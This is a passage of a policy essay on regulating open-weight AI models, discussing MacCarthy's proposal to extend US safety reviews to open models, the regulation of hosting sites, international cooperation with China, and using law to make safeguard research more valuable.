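Governments can address the adoption problem, which grants for technical research cannot solve. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models. He wants the reviews to include them, and wants all AI models sold in the United States, including Chinese ones, to be required to comply with US safety rules.

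MacCarthy rejects the claim that users' ability to remove safeguards makes such rules pointless. He notes that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, though this comparison is weak because a company can close an account but can't recall a download. His better argument is that most people get open models through hosting sites and cloud companies, which a government can regulate. Taking dangerous models off those sites wouldn't stop a determined attacker with a saved copy, but it would make altered versions harder for novices to find. In the earlier formula, this would raise the share of opportunistic misuse that a safeguard deters.

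NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, an older US government report, warned that the risks would persist despite national rules if other countries able to build such models didn't restrict them too. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers, with access to the American market as an incentive. That incentive might work on companies that want American customers, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere.

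Kim wants most of her proposed US restrictions to apply only if the government finds that open models pose an unacceptable risk, and she hopes that robust safeguards will make the restrictions unnecessary. But law can also make research on safeguards more valuable. If a government required developers to filter their training data, for example, they would have a reason to use a better filter developed with a grant. Until then, a donor who wants better safeguards might achieve more by funding a campaign to require them than by funding another method that developers can ignore.
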